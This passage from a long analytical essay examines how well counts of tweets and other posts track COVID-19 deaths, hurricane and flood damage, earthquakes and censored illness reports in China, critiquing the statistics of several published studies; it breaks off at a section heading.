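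Turiel and colleagues counted everyone who tweeted about the virus, so their count mixes the two kinds of post. They suggest their results were weaker in the United States partly because Americans had already heard so much about the virus from elsewhere. If so, the method works best in the short period after residents notice something and before the rest of the world does. That period was nearly over by the time tweets surged in Italy.

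### Counting only tweets about a death

Counting only people who report the death of someone they knew can reduce the influence of news. Adhikari, Imran and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Mentions of Death in Covid-19 Tweets*, using English-language tweets from March 2020 to March 2021. They searched for phrases such as "my … died" and "lost … battle," then removed reposts, near-duplicates and most tweets with links, which left about 69,000 tweets. A language model trained on human labels then picked out about 40,000 that seemed to describe the COVID-19 death of someone the user knew.

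The researchers compared weekly counts with official deaths in the United Kingdom and the United States, and monthly counts in four countries with fewer tweets. They used Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two series follows a straight line.

| | All COVID-19 tweets | Tweets with death phrases | Tweets the model also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
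| United States | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| India | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Canada | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Italy | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Australia | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

In the United States, the total number of tweets about COVID-19 was almost unrelated to deaths over the year, while the number of tweets about a personal loss tracked deaths fairly closely. Most of this improvement came from the simple phrase search. Adding the language model improved the match a lot in India but worsened it, by varying amounts, in Canada, Italy and Australia, where there were few tweets to analyze. Italy had only 303 accepted tweets, partly because the study excluded tweets in Italian.

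The total volume of US tweets about COVID-19 matched deaths reasonably well until about October 2020. After that, the virus was no longer new, and people tweeted about it less even when many were dying. So a count of all tweets about an epidemic may track deaths in the first months but stop doing so later. The tweets about individual deaths, however, continued to follow the official figures.

Filtering brings q, the share of people who post without having witnessed anything, close to zero in the formula for the two towns. The remaining tweets should then depend mostly on how many people have lost someone. Some error is still possible, because several relatives may tweet about the same death, and people in some communities may be less likely to announce a death on Twitter.

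The filtered count also has a serious disadvantage for early warning, because people can tweet about a death only after it happens. Users who mentioned when the death happened mostly said it was the same day or the day before. These tweets could therefore help estimate current deaths while official reports are delayed, but they could not have predicted April's deaths in February, when Italy had reported only a handful.

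The tweets are also scarce. The model accepted 25,058 from the United States, about one for every 22 official deaths. Spread evenly over 50 states and 56 weeks, that would be about nine tweets per state per week, so a weekly ranking of the smaller states would be mostly noise. Adhikari and colleagues had similar trouble when they divided the deaths by sex and age. The balance of men and women in the tweets had a correlation of 0.52 with official figures in the United States but −0.01 in the United Kingdom, and the age groups matched poorly in both countries.

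The study compares changes over time within each country, so it doesn't show whether tweets about deaths would rank regions better than all COVID-19 tweets do. But it gives a good reason to test this, since much of what people post about an epidemic is unrelated to how many people are dying nearby.

### Fear, headlines and half a billion tweets

People who worry about a disease may be judging their own risk correctly, even if they haven't lost anyone to it. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Three dimensions of COVID‐19 risk perceptions and their socioeconomic correlates*, using 502 million US tweets from 4.9 million users in 2020 and 2021. The researchers measured the share of users mentioning the virus each day who also used words from each of three categories: being at risk (such as "unsafe"), the severity of the disease (such as "fatal"), and negative feelings (such as "scared").

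Negative feelings and talk of being at risk both peaked after 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and the United States had very few deaths. Talk of severity peaked in the week of 28 May, when the national death toll passed 100,000. People seem to have been responding to headlines in all three cases. Daily cases and deaths did not reach their 2020 peak until the end of the year.

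The match improved in 2021, when all three measures broadly followed the epidemic. Negative feelings rose about a month before cases and deaths, and talk of severity rose about a month after. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people had learned to judge the risk from the figures. If so, the tweets became more accurate by following official data, and would be less useful as a substitute for it. The early rise in negative feelings is more promising, but the researchers judged these patterns by looking at graphs, and two waves in one year are too few to show that it is reliable.

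These results don't directly contradict the Italian study, because Qiao and colleagues measured the share of people tweeting about the virus who used certain words, rather than tweet intensity. If 1,000 people in a city tweet about the virus and 100 use a frightened word, the score is 10 percent. If an outbreak raises those numbers to 5,000 and 500, the score is still 10 percent, although tweet intensity has risen fivefold. The word lists are also crude. "Dead" counts as a sign that someone thinks the disease is severe, so people repeating the news of 100,000 deaths would raise the score whatever they thought.

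Across 1,032 counties, Twitter users in places with more poverty, more uninsured people and less education talked less about how severe the disease was and how likely they were to catch it. So did users in counties with a larger share of Black residents, even though, as Qiao and colleagues note, Black Americans were dying of COVID-19 at 2.4 times the rate of white Americans. Ranking counties by how much their users tweeted about risk could therefore have put some of the most endangered places relatively low on the list.

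The correlations were weak (about −0.2 or closer to zero), so each characteristic accounts for 4 percent or less of the variation between counties. Qiao and colleagues also did not compare the counties' tweets with their COVID-19 deaths. Their findings show that who lives in a place affects what people there post, but not how badly this would distort a ranking of counties by deaths.

### Later tests in Britain

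*Evaluation of Twitter data for an emerging crisis* follows Turiel and colleagues most directly and also credits its results to the wisdom of crowds. It compares daily tweets with daily deaths in five English cities between February and August 2020. The researchers shifted the tweet curve later, one day at a time, until it best matched the death curve. With the most general search terms, the best shift was 6 days in London, 17 in Birmingham and Leicester, 21 in Liverpool and 22 in Manchester. After shifting, Spearman's correlations were between 0.7 and 0.95 across all the searches and cities.

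These high correlations are less impressive than they look, because both curves rose to a single peak and then declined, and any two curves of that shape will match quite well if one is shifted to the best position. National news could also explain the differences in timing more simply than local insight. If it set off tweets in every city at about the same time, the delay between tweets and deaths would be shortest where deaths came first, and London was the first of these cities to be badly hit. An official in Manchester could not have predicted the date of the peak from tweets without knowing whether to expect London's delay of 6 days or one closer to 22. The study also doesn't test whether cities with more tweets per head had more deaths per head, which would be the British equivalent of the Italian finding.

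A 2022 study, *A chronological and geographical analysis of personal reports of COVID-19 on Twitter*, comes closer to that test. It counts tweets in which people in the UK appeared to describe a probable or possible case of COVID-19. Each region's share of these tweets broadly matched its share of laboratory-confirmed cases. The number of tweets rose sharply from around the beginning of March 2020, and confirmed cases from the middle or end of the month. In many regions, some of these tweets appeared before the first confirmed case.

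Since Britain was testing few people at the time, some of these users probably had infections that official figures missed. Others may have had colds, and the tweets alone can't show how many. Tweets and cases also matched across regions partly because regions with more people tend to have a larger share of both. Comparing tweets per person with later deaths per person, instead of with early tests, would show whether these reports located the worst outbreaks or only the largest populations.

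## Do residents' posts measure storms, floods and earthquakes better than models and gauges?

A storm does visible damage within a day or two, and governments and insurers later record the cost. This makes storms a fairer test of post counts than the first weeks of COVID-19, when people tweeting could not see the virus spreading around them.

### Hurricane Sandy

Sandy reached New Jersey on 29 October 2012. *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* (Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared where people tweeted about the storm with where it did the most damage. The researchers collected 52.55 million tweets containing words such as "sandy," "frankenstorm" and "flooding," posted between 15 October and 12 November. They could assign a location to only 9.7 million, about 18 percent.

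Across 50 US metropolitan areas, people nearer Superstorm Sandy's path tweeted about it more, though distance made no difference beyond about 1,200 to 1,500 kilometres, according to the humanitarian technology blog iRevolutions. People in the path also retweeted less, so tweets from the worst-hit places were less likely to be copies of one another. James Bagrow, a researcher who was not involved, told Science News ("A storm of tweets followed Superstorm Sandy's path") that the lower rate of retweeting suggests more new information was coming from there.

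The harder test was within New Jersey and New York, where almost everyone was close to the storm. For each ZIP code, the researchers compared tweets per resident with damage per resident, measured by federal aid and insurance claims. Their 2015 preprint gives a Kendall correlation of 0.32, a Spearman correlation of 0.46 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.5. Manuel Cebrian, one of the researchers, was surprised to find any correlation.

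At a Kendall correlation of 0.32, an agency using tweets to judge which of two neighbourhoods had more damage would be wrong about one time in three. If tweets and damage followed bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of 0.5, about a third of the areas in the top tenth for tweets would also be in the top tenth for damage, compared with a tenth by chance. iRevolutions interprets the study as showing that worries about unrepresentative users are inconsequential, but these figures are consistent with substantial errors of that kind.

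Unlike the Italian COVID-19 study, this one measures both posts and harm per person, so a large population can't produce the match by itself. But dividing both by the number of residents can produce a misleading match. A beach town with many holiday homes has few permanent residents, so its damage per resident will look high. If visitors and reporters also tweet from there, its tweets per resident will look high too, even if the people whose homes flooded post nothing.

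### Why the match improved after the storm

The correlation between posting activity and damage was weakest at the peak of the disaster and strongest for activity that persisted afterwards. People are most alarmed when a hurricane arrives, including those who will suffer no damage, and their posts obscure the differences between places.

In an invented example of the formula for witnesses and non-witnesses, a storm damages the homes of 10 percent of users in one town and 1 percent in another.

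| | Day of landfall | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unharmed users who post | 5% | 0.2% |
| Share of harmed users who post | 10% | 4% |
| Posters per 1,000 users, badly hit town | 55 | 5.8 |
| Posters per 1,000 users, lightly hit town | 50.5 | 2.4 |
| Badly hit ÷ lightly hit | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Users harmed by a disaster post less about it in the second week than in the first, but unharmed users lose interest much faster. The number of posts therefore becomes a better guide to damage as posting declines.

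The match between posts and damage also becomes harder to distort with time. If unharmed users in the lightly hit town posted a tenth more than those in the other town, the lightly hit town would have slightly more posts than the other on the day of landfall. A week later, the same difference would raise its count only from 2.4 to 2.6 per 1,000. Power cuts in the worst-hit streets would further weaken the match on the first day.

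But the later counts are small. With 1,000 users in each town, chance would typically shift the gap between the towns by about 2.9 posts, and the gap is only 3.4. Adding up several days of posts would help but add delay. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues advise officials to watch activity levels during the disaster and then, immediately afterwards, how long activity persists. The second piece of advice has better support, but following it sacrifices some of the speed that makes tweets attractive.

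The researchers also tried the method on 12 other disasters. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it worked in 11 of them, failing only for a flood in Alaska. This supports the method more than a higher correlation for Sandy alone would have.

### Did Twitter beat the federal damage model?

Bohannon (2016), in *Twitter can predict hurricane damage as well as emergency agencies*, reported that Twitter was "slightly better than FEMA's own models" at predicting the location and severity of damage, and Motherboard repeated the claim. The abstract of the published study makes the weaker claim that tweets per person correlate strongly with damage per person. The 2015 preprint compares tweets with the federal model, but it reports only that tweets correlated with the model about as well as they did with actual damage.

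That comparison can't show whether the tweets or the model tracked damage more accurately. If tweets have a correlation of 0.46 with both damage and the model, the model's own correlation with damage could be anything from −0.58 to 1, so the model could be useless or perfect. To find out which did better, researchers have to score both against the same damage figures in the same places.

Even a slight win on that test would be weak evidence that posts do better. If there were 500 ZIP code areas and they were independent, chance would typically move a correlation of 0.46 by about 0.04. The test also covers only one storm. Bohannon's headline says "as well as," which is a safer claim than "better than."

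The comparison also depends on timing. FEMA's *Hazus for Hurricane Modeling* (2021) explains that the model combines peak gusts with terrain roughness and tree cover to calculate the expected damage to buildings from wind and flying debris. Users can link it to a storm surge model. Because it can run on a forecast, it can produce a map before any damage occurs. FEMA then improves the map by flying over the affected areas. Tweets that are most informative several days after landfall should therefore be compared with the improved map as much as with the original calculation.

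Agencies can use both tweets and damage models. A model can be wrong because, for instance, its surge data are poor or a building is weaker than its age suggests, while tweet counts can mislead because people tweet more in some towns than in others. Since these errors have different causes, they should partly cancel. If the model had the same 0.46 correlation with damage as the tweets, it would account for 21 percent of the variation alone and 29 percent with the tweets added. It would be useful to measure the actual gain from combining them, which comparing Twitter with FEMA doesn't do.

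### Damage that FEMA missed in Houston

Tweets could also help by revealing damaged homes that official estimates left out, even if they ranked neighbourhoods no better overall. *Lessons from Harvey* looked for such homes in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, after Hurricane Harvey. The researchers estimated damage property by property from tweets sent during the flood that called for help and gave an address. They found that FEMA's estimates left out 36 to 53 percent of the damage estimated this way.

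Government Executive's *FEMA Misses Hurricane Damage Reported On Twitter* (2018) summarised this as FEMA failing to capture almost half of the damage reported on social media. That is fair, but easy to misread as FEMA missing half of all the damage. If tweets pointed to 1,000 damaged properties and FEMA missed 450 of them, FEMA might still have listed tens of thousands of others that nobody tweeted about. Judging which source was more complete requires knowing how many damaged properties each one missed that the other recorded.

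A call for help is also an indirect measure of damage. Someone trapped by water in the street may need a boat even if their house stays dry. But a post that gives an address and describes a need is much stronger evidence than a general tweet about Harvey. The study makes a good case for checking the addresses people post, especially because initial FEMA estimates can arrive several weeks late.

Official measures of Harvey did not agree with one another either. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction* (Mihunov, Jafari and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.47 between flood depth and damage per resident across 36 counties. Counties with deeper water tended to have less damage per resident, perhaps because much of the deep water was on land with few buildings.

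This limits how well any count of posts could do, because when two measures have a correlation of −0.47 with each other, nothing can have a correlation above about 0.51 with both. A count that tracked damage closely would track depth poorly, and vice versa. A hydrologist judging by depth and an insurer judging by damage could therefore each reasonably call the same tweets inaccurate.

### Estimating losses from Reddit and the news

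The Sandy study counted tweets without analyzing what people wrote about damage. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* used language models to estimate each county's losses from what people wrote. It covered 2017 US disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, and used SHELDUS, a national database of disaster losses, as ground truth.

The researchers collected about 3,000 Reddit posts from 54 local forums and used each forum's name to assign its posts to a county. They also collected nearly 7,000 news articles by searching for each county and the type of disaster. A model summarised the reported losses for each county, then classified property damage as low (under $10,000), medium or high (over $1 million) and whether anyone had died as yes or no.

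The scores below are for GPT-4o, one of three models tested. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the possible answers, so a model cannot do well by always giving the most common answer. Random guessing would score about 0.33 or less on property damage and 0.5 or less on deaths.

| | California floods | Harvey | Irma | Southeast tornadoes | California wildfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
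| Property damage, news | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Property damage, Reddit | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Deaths, news | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Deaths, Reddit | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o did better than guessing on property damage only for Hurricane Harvey. News articles, in which reporters count and name the dead, were fairly useful for deaths. Reddit posts were useful for deaths only for Hurricane Irma.

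These results don't contradict the Sandy study, because estimating a county's damage in dollars is a different and harder task. People rarely put a dollar figure on the damage they see, and no one on a local forum knows the county's total. A model could correctly detect that many roofs were gone and still have no basis for choosing between $900,000 and $2 million in damage. Ranking the counties by posts per resident would avoid that problem, but the researchers did not try it.

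Location was another weakness, at least for the news. The researchers checked only 12 articles for each disaster, too few for a precise figure, and found that the share matched to the right county ranged from 0 percent for a group of storms in Texas and nearby states to 92 percent for the California floods. Only three of the 12 articles about Harvey were matched correctly, yet Harvey produced the best property scores in the table. The researchers suggest that the large amount of material about Harvey made up for the location errors.

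Some of the apparent errors may come from the official database, SHELDUS. News and Reddit posts about Irma mentioned deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, where SHELDUS records none. The database counts conservatively and includes only direct losses, so a newspaper might correctly report a death during the clean-up that the database leaves out.

### Matching weeks instead of places

The validation of the DisImpact index, which tracks how prominent different kinds of harm are in posts each week, has the same difficulty with ground truth. Yao and colleagues compared their index of social impacts from the 2024 hurricanes with weekly FEMA recovery funding, and their index of physical impacts from the 2025 California wildfires with satellite measurements of heat from the fires. Because official data may come later than posts, they also shifted one series against the other by up to three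 weeks. These are the Spearman correlations.

| Shift in weeks | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane posts and FEMA funding | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.53 | −0.55 | −0.47 |
| Wildfire posts and satellite detections | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.29 | 0.42 | −0.55 | 0.53 | −0.33 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that posts anticipate FEMA funding by about three weeks, because the correlation is 0.44 at a shift of −3. But their formula adds the shift to the week of the official figure, so −3 compares posts with funding from three weeks earlier, which implies that posts follow funding. At +3, which compares posts with funding three weeks later, the correlation is −0.47.

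The labels may be reversed, but the evidence would be weak either way. The hurricane posts cover about 13 weeks. Over so few weeks, two unrelated series would have a Spearman correlation above 0.56 or below -0.56 about one time in 20, and all seven hurricane correlations fall between those values. Three hurricanes also formed within four weeks, so funding after one could easily coincide with posts about the next.

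Shifting the satellite series by one week changes the wildfire correlation from 0.42 to −0.55, and shifting it another week changes it to 0.53. If posts followed the fires, the correlation should weaken gradually as the shift grows, so these swings look more like the result of a few unusual weeks. The match at zero shift is encouraging, since people do post about fires while they burn, but data from two fires in different months would have been more informative than seven shifts of the same series.

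Neither comparison tests whether posts can identify the places that need help, because both combine all locations into one weekly figure. That figure could track the rise and fall of a disaster perfectly even if the posts pointed to the wrong counties.

### Tides that residents notice

A gauge is harder to beat than a damage model because it measures the water directly. But a tide gauge doesn't measure whether the water is causing trouble. To judge that, US officials assign most gauges a threshold height for minor flooding, and higher thresholds for moderate and major flooding. These thresholds are not well standardised. Since 2004, the tide has passed the minor flood threshold on 25 percent of days in Wilmington, North Carolina, and on none in Bar Harbor, Maine.

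Moore and Obradovich (2020), in *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, used tweets to estimate the water height at which people begin to notice flooding. An event's remarkability is how much it increases posting on the subject compared with an ordinary day. A flood over a main road is more remarkable than one of the same size over farmland, so the measure includes some of the consequences that a gauge doesn't measure. Tweets also cover more places than gauges do, since the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States have 3,700 miles of shore but only about 132 tide gauges with long records.

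The researchers collected tweets by more than five million people, located in shoreline counties from Maine to Texas, between March 2014 and November 2016. About 473,000 tweets contained a word or phrase that might refer to flooding, such as "high water," "storm drain" or "sandbags." The search terms also included "tide," "crest" and "drenched," which matched many tweets about other subjects. The researchers read 3,305 of these tweets from three counties and found that 64 percent were not about flooding.

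Irrelevant tweets matter less here than they would in a ranking of counties, because the study compares each county with itself at different tides, and they were no more common at high tide than at low tide. They add a roughly constant amount to the count, which makes a real increase look proportionally smaller. If 36 of every 100 supposed flood tweets are genuine, the genuine ones must rise by 69 percent to raise the total by 25 percent. The irrelevant tweets would therefore make residents seem slower to notice a flood than they are.

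Before estimating new thresholds, Moore and Obradovich checked whether flood tweets increased at the existing ones. Across all counties, weekly flood tweets rose slightly when the tide reached the official minor flood height and steeply at higher tides. This is the study's best evidence that the tweets contain information about tides, because officials had set the thresholds without looking at Twitter.

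### Finding the change-point

The researchers then looked for each county's own threshold with a change-point model. It assumes that the tide has no effect on flood tweets until it reaches some height A, and that above A the number of tweets jumps and then keeps rising:

flood tweets = usual level + jump + slope × (tide height − A) + other influences.

The jump and slope apply only when the tide is higher than A. The value of A is the one that best fitted the daily counts, out of those tested in 2-centimetre steps from the county's median tide to its 99th percentile. The other influences are rainfall that day and over five days, the number of people tweeting, and the month.

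A change-point doesn't necessarily mark a noticeable flood, since the increase may be tiny at first. Moore and Obradovich therefore defined the noticeable threshold as the height at which flood tweets are 25 percent above their usual level. If the jump is already that large, the threshold is A. If it is smaller, the threshold is

A + (0.25 − jump) ÷ slope.

For example, suppose tweets jump by 10 percent at 1.60 metres and rise by another 50 percentage points per metre above that. They reach a 25 percent increase after a further 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30 metres, so the threshold is 1.90 metres. If the official threshold there were 2.20 metres, residents would be noticing floods at tides 30 centimetres below it.

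The method gave a result in 140 counties. In 116 of them, the noticeable threshold was statistically indistinguishable from the official one at the nearest gauge. It was higher in two counties and lower in 22, including those of Miami, New York and Boston. The 22 counties have more than 13 million residents in total, most of whom may never have had water in their street.

The official thresholds may not be accurate in all 116 counties where they matched the estimate from tweets. Where few people tweet, that estimate is so uncertain that even a large difference would go undetected, and the researchers note that this makes rural counties less likely to stand out.

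Some of the 24 differences are probably due to chance. With this many comparisons, Moore and Obradovich expected about six false positives. If false positives are equally likely in both directions, about three would fall each way. Chance could therefore explain the two counties with a higher threshold, but not most of the 22 with a lower one.

However, the method may favour low thresholds. At some gauges, the water passed the minor flood height on only one or two days in nearly three years. That height is above the 99th percentile, and the computer didn't look for change-points that high. In those places, the noticeable threshold could reach the official one only if tweets started rising slowly at a lower tide. The researchers also discarded models in which tweets fell as the tide rose. This is reasonable, since a higher tide shouldn't make floods less noticeable, but it removes evidence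 that would count against the method.

Moore and Obradovich are more confident in their findings because the 22 counties cluster around Boston, New York, southern New Jersey and the Texas coast, even though they analysed each county separately. Five of the seven Texas counties with enough data had a lower threshold than the official one. The clusters are good evidence against pure chance, but neighbouring counties have the same storms and often the same television news, so the five Texas counties provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

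### Beaumont and Wilmington

The largest gap was near Beaumont, Texas, where flood tweets in two neighbouring counties increased at tides half a metre below the official minor flood height. The tide at the gauge never reached the official height during the study, so anyone relying on the gauge would have concluded there were no coastal floods.

Residents' tweets describe at least ten moderately or very serious events. They wrote about cancelled school, dangerous roads and being unable to get to or from work. In this case, residents clearly identified disruption that the official threshold missed.

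The gauge did measure the tide correctly, though. Nearly all of these floods came with moderate or heavy rain, and Moore and Obradovich suggest that high tides made them worse by preventing the rain from draining away. Flood tweets still rose with the tide after the researchers accounted for rainfall, which supports this explanation. But their rainfall figures are daily averages for a whole county. An hour of intense rain can flood one town without raising the county's average much, and the storms that bring such rain may also push up the tide. Rain could therefore still explain part of the tide's apparent effect.

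It hardly matters to someone on a flooded road in Beaumont whether the water came from the sea or from rain. An engineer choosing between a sea wall and better drains needs to know the source, which a count of tweets can't show.

In Wilmington, by contrast, the official threshold is only 0.25 metres above the average daily high tide, and the gauge recorded more than 150 flood days during the study, about one a week. These floods usually cover only one low-lying highway through undeveloped land. Tweets suggested that residents notice flooding once the water reaches 0.33 metres, which happens about once every two weeks.

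On its own, Wilmington's result could be one of the expected false positives, or people there might have stopped posting about a familiar nuisance. The highway makes the result more believable because it is a separate reason to think the official threshold is too low to matter to most residents. A similar check would be useful for the other 23 counties, where a list of road closures or calls to the fire department could show whether water was blocking roads or causing other problems on the days when people tweeted about it.

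In comments the journal published with the study, one referee asked whether the biggest discrepancies might come from counties with few Twitter users. Moore and Obradovich tested this and found that having fewer users made a county's threshold less certain, but not consistently higher or lower. Another criticism was that the study only counted flood tweets, whereas other researchers had checked theirs for fear or mentions of damage. Reading the tweets would have removed much of the 64 percent that were irrelevant, and a language model could now do this cheaply.

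The most serious objection was that the method depends on how sensitive local people are to floods. Collecting more tweets can't fix this. Two towns with the same flooding on similar streets will have different thresholds if residents of one react more readily. The tweet-based threshold is therefore best used to find places where the official one should be rechecked. In Beaumont, one afternoon of reading tweets would have been enough to find flooded roads.

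### Earthquakes

Posts about earthquakes are less ambiguous, because an earthquake starts at a definite moment and people who feel one rarely mistake it for anything else. But seismometers are also the hardest official source for posts to outperform, since they detect shaking that no human can feel and work while everyone is asleep.

In 2010, Takeshi Sakaki and colleagues built a system in Japan that treated every Twitter user as a sensor. *Using Twitter Data to Monitor Natural Disaster Social Dynamics* describes a program that first classified tweets by whether they were about an earthquake happening now, using their keywords, their length and the words around the keywords. A second program estimated the earthquake's centre from the users' locations and updated the estimate as more tweets came in. The researchers reported a 96 percent chance of detecting an earthquake.

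That figure applies to earthquakes strong enough for most people indoors to feel, in a country with many Twitter users. Paul Earle and colleagues at the US Geological Survey (USGS) tested a detector on tweets worldwide and published the results in 2011. It flagged sudden increases in tweets containing the word "earthquake" in several languages, much like the surge score described earlier but over minutes instead of days. In five months it found 48 earthquakes and raised two false alarms.

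The American detector's 48 correct alarms out of 50 also come to 96 percent, but that is the share of alarms that were genuine, while the Japanese figure is the share of noticeable earthquakes that the system detected. The USGS catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes in the same five months, so the American detector found fewer than 1 percent of them.

Most of the missed earthquakes were too weak or too remote for people to feel, and nobody needed an urgent warning about them. A fairer measure of misses would count only earthquakes that shook populated areas. Even by that measure, a detector that relies on tweets will do badly where few people use Twitter or where the shaking brings down the phone network.

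About three quarters of the detections from tweets came within two minutes of the start of the earthquake, considerably faster than seismometers could manage in parts of the world that have few of them. Tweets lose this advantage in places like Japan and California, where a seismometer is usually close enough to register the shaking within seconds. Earle and colleagues also found that tweets alone could not give an accurate location or magnitude. A sudden burst of tweets can therefore alert seismologists to a possible earthquake, but they still need instruments to measure it.

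The USGS gets more detailed information from residents through Did You Feel It?, an online questionnaire that anyone can fill in after an earthquake, even if they felt nothing. Unlike people who post on social media, respondents all answer the same questions, such as how strong the shaking was, whether objects fell off shelves and whether the building was damaged.

The program scores each answer, averages the scores within a ZIP code or a small square on the map, and converts the result to a standard scale of intensity, which is the strength of shaking in a particular place, unlike magnitude, which is the size of the whole earthquake. The USGS combines these reports with seismometer readings in ShakeMap, its map of the shaking. The reports are most useful between instruments, where the USGS would otherwise have to calculate how much the shaking weakened with distance.

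Unlike a count of tweets, Did You Feel It? records where people were during the earthquake and separates a rattled window from a fallen chimney. The number of replies does not determine the intensity it assigns, so if 5,000 people in a city report swinging lamps and 20 in a village report toppled bookcases, the village gets the higher intensity. The system still depends on volunteers, and people who felt nothing have little reason to visit the site, so it probably overstates the shaking at the edges of the affected area.

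## What do online reactions show when officials know less than residents, or conceal what they know?

A seismometer records shaking within seconds, but an official count of sick people depends on a long chain of steps. A patient has to get a test, a laboratory has to return the result, and a health department has to publish it. The count can fall behind events because reports are slow, because too few people get tested, or because someone has a reason to publish a low number. When all three happen at once,

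cases published today = new cases on an earlier day × share tested × share published.

Suppose 4,000 people in a city catch a disease today, and daily infections have been doubling every five days. If test results take ten days, today's official figure covers a day when 1,000 people caught it. If a fifth of them were tested and officials publish half of the positive results, the city announces 100 cases, a fortieth of today's true number. Delay lowers the figure by a factor of four, scarce testing by five and concealment by two. An outsider who works out that the figure is forty times too low may suspect a cover-up, although concealment contributes least.

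Residents can sometimes see what the figure leaves out.

| Why the figure is low | What it leaves out | What a resident may see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People who fell ill in the past few days | A relative with a fever tonight |
| Too little testing or measuring | Patients who never got a test | A clinic turning people away |
| An incentive to understate | Cases, deaths or pollution that officials know about | A queue of hearses, or haze on a day of officially clean air |

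If the delay and the two shares stay the same, the published figure also doubles every five days. Its trend is then right even though its level is wrong, so researchers can still learn from comparing posts with an official count they don't fully trust.

### Posts about being ill

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison with Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, in *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*. They searched the posts of 250 million users, about half of those active on the site, for 167 words related to COVID-19. After removing reposts, they had almost 15 million posts from November 2019 to March 2020. People labelled 11,575 of these, and a program trained on the labels identified about 492,000 "sick posts," which reported symptoms or a diagnosis. Four in five were about the user or a close relative.

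The researchers then tested whether sick posts helped to predict the new cases that China announced each day. Past cases already predict future cases to some extent, so posts should get credit only for what they add. In outline, the model was

change in cases today = effect of earlier changes in cases + effect of changes in sick posts over the previous 20 days + a correction for 12 February.

The correction was necessary because tests were scarce. On 12 February, Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test. It announced almost 15,000 new cases in one day, most of them people the old definition had left out.

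Increases in sick posts predicted increases in official cases 1 to 14 days later. Adding the posts raised the model's adjusted R-squared by 0.128. Other posts about COVID-19 were much weaker predictors, just as tweets about a personal loss tracked deaths better than general talk about the virus did.

The posts led the official count by up to 19 days in Hubei and by 2 to 8 days elsewhere. Many people in Hubei were posting to find a test or a hospital bed. If someone posted on the first day of a fever and tested positive ten days later, the post would come ten days before the official case. The posts therefore probably revealed existing infections that officials had not yet counted, rather than predicting new ones.

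An official in January 2020 could not have used this exact method, because the researchers chose their keywords by reading Weibo from late January to March to see which words people were using. The model also estimates 20 separate effects of sick posts from only 122 days of one epidemic, and Shen and colleagues did not test it on a later outbreak.

The posts were also much better at showing when cases would rise than where they were. About 3 percent of the posts carried a location. Hubei produced only 18 percent of the sick posts with a location, although it had about 83 percent of mainland China's confirmed cases by the end of March 2020. Because Hubei has roughly 4 percent of the mainland's population, that is about five times as many sick posts per resident as in the rest of the country, but it had more than 100 times as many cases per resident.

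Winter colds probably explain much of the difference. One of the study's examples of a sick post is from a person who had been coughing for over a month, and another describes a villager who felt unwell after drinking too much. Posts like these could come from anywhere in China, which narrows the gap between Hubei and the other provinces.

Counting posts without reading them is even less informative about local conditions. *Data Mining and Content Analysis of the Chinese Social Media Platform Weibo* (2020) compared the number of early posts from Wuhan with official case counts and found an R-squared of 0.62 for Hubei and 0.65 for the rest of mainland China. If the posts had mainly reflected what people in Wuhan could see around them, they should have matched Hubei's cases much better. Posts and cases were rising steeply in both areas, and two rising series nearly always correlate.

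Most Weibo users gave no early warning of COVID-19. *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) followed 52,268 randomly chosen accounts and found little attention to the disease until the government acknowledged on 20 January that it was spreading between people.

### What censorship removes

Some people in Wuhan knew about the outbreak early. On 30 December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang told former classmates in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him four days later, accusing him of spreading false information. Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata (2020) found in *Censored Contagion* that the Chinese live-streaming service YY began blocking 45 terms related to the outbreak on 31 December. One was a phrase meaning "Wuhan unknown pneumonia," which a researcher looking for early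 signs of the outbreak would have searched for.

Shen and colleagues collected their posts after the event, so they could not see any that censors had deleted. They argue that this hardly mattered, citing a study of December 2019 to February 2020 which found that censors removed only 1.7 posts per thousand, generally ones about the government's mistakes rather than individuals' symptoms.

A low average deletion rate can hide a serious loss in one place. Suppose people write a million posts about an illness and censors delete 1,700 of them. If 1,500 of the deleted posts came from one city, whose residents had written 2,000, only 500 of that city's posts remain. A city where 600 posts survive would then appear to have more illness, although its residents had much less to report.

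Censorship can also make the number of posts about a danger appear to fall as the danger grows. If censors delete a tenth of 1,000 posts in a quiet week and four fifths of 3,000 in a crisis week, the visible count falls from 900 to 600. Dividing by the number of active users or comparing with an ordinary week won't correct this, because neither step restores the deleted posts.

Saving posts quickly lets researchers count those that censors later delete. The Weiboscope project, which supplied the data for Zhu, Fu and colleagues, checks each account every 15 to 20 minutes. When a post has disappeared, the program requests it again, and a "permission denied" message indicates that a censor removed it. Researchers can also look for places where deletions suddenly increase, though censors may be reacting to a protest or an insult to an official rather than to an illness.

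No program can save a post that a filter blocked before it appeared or that someone was too afraid to write. Reprimanding one doctor may have silenced many others.

### China in December 2022

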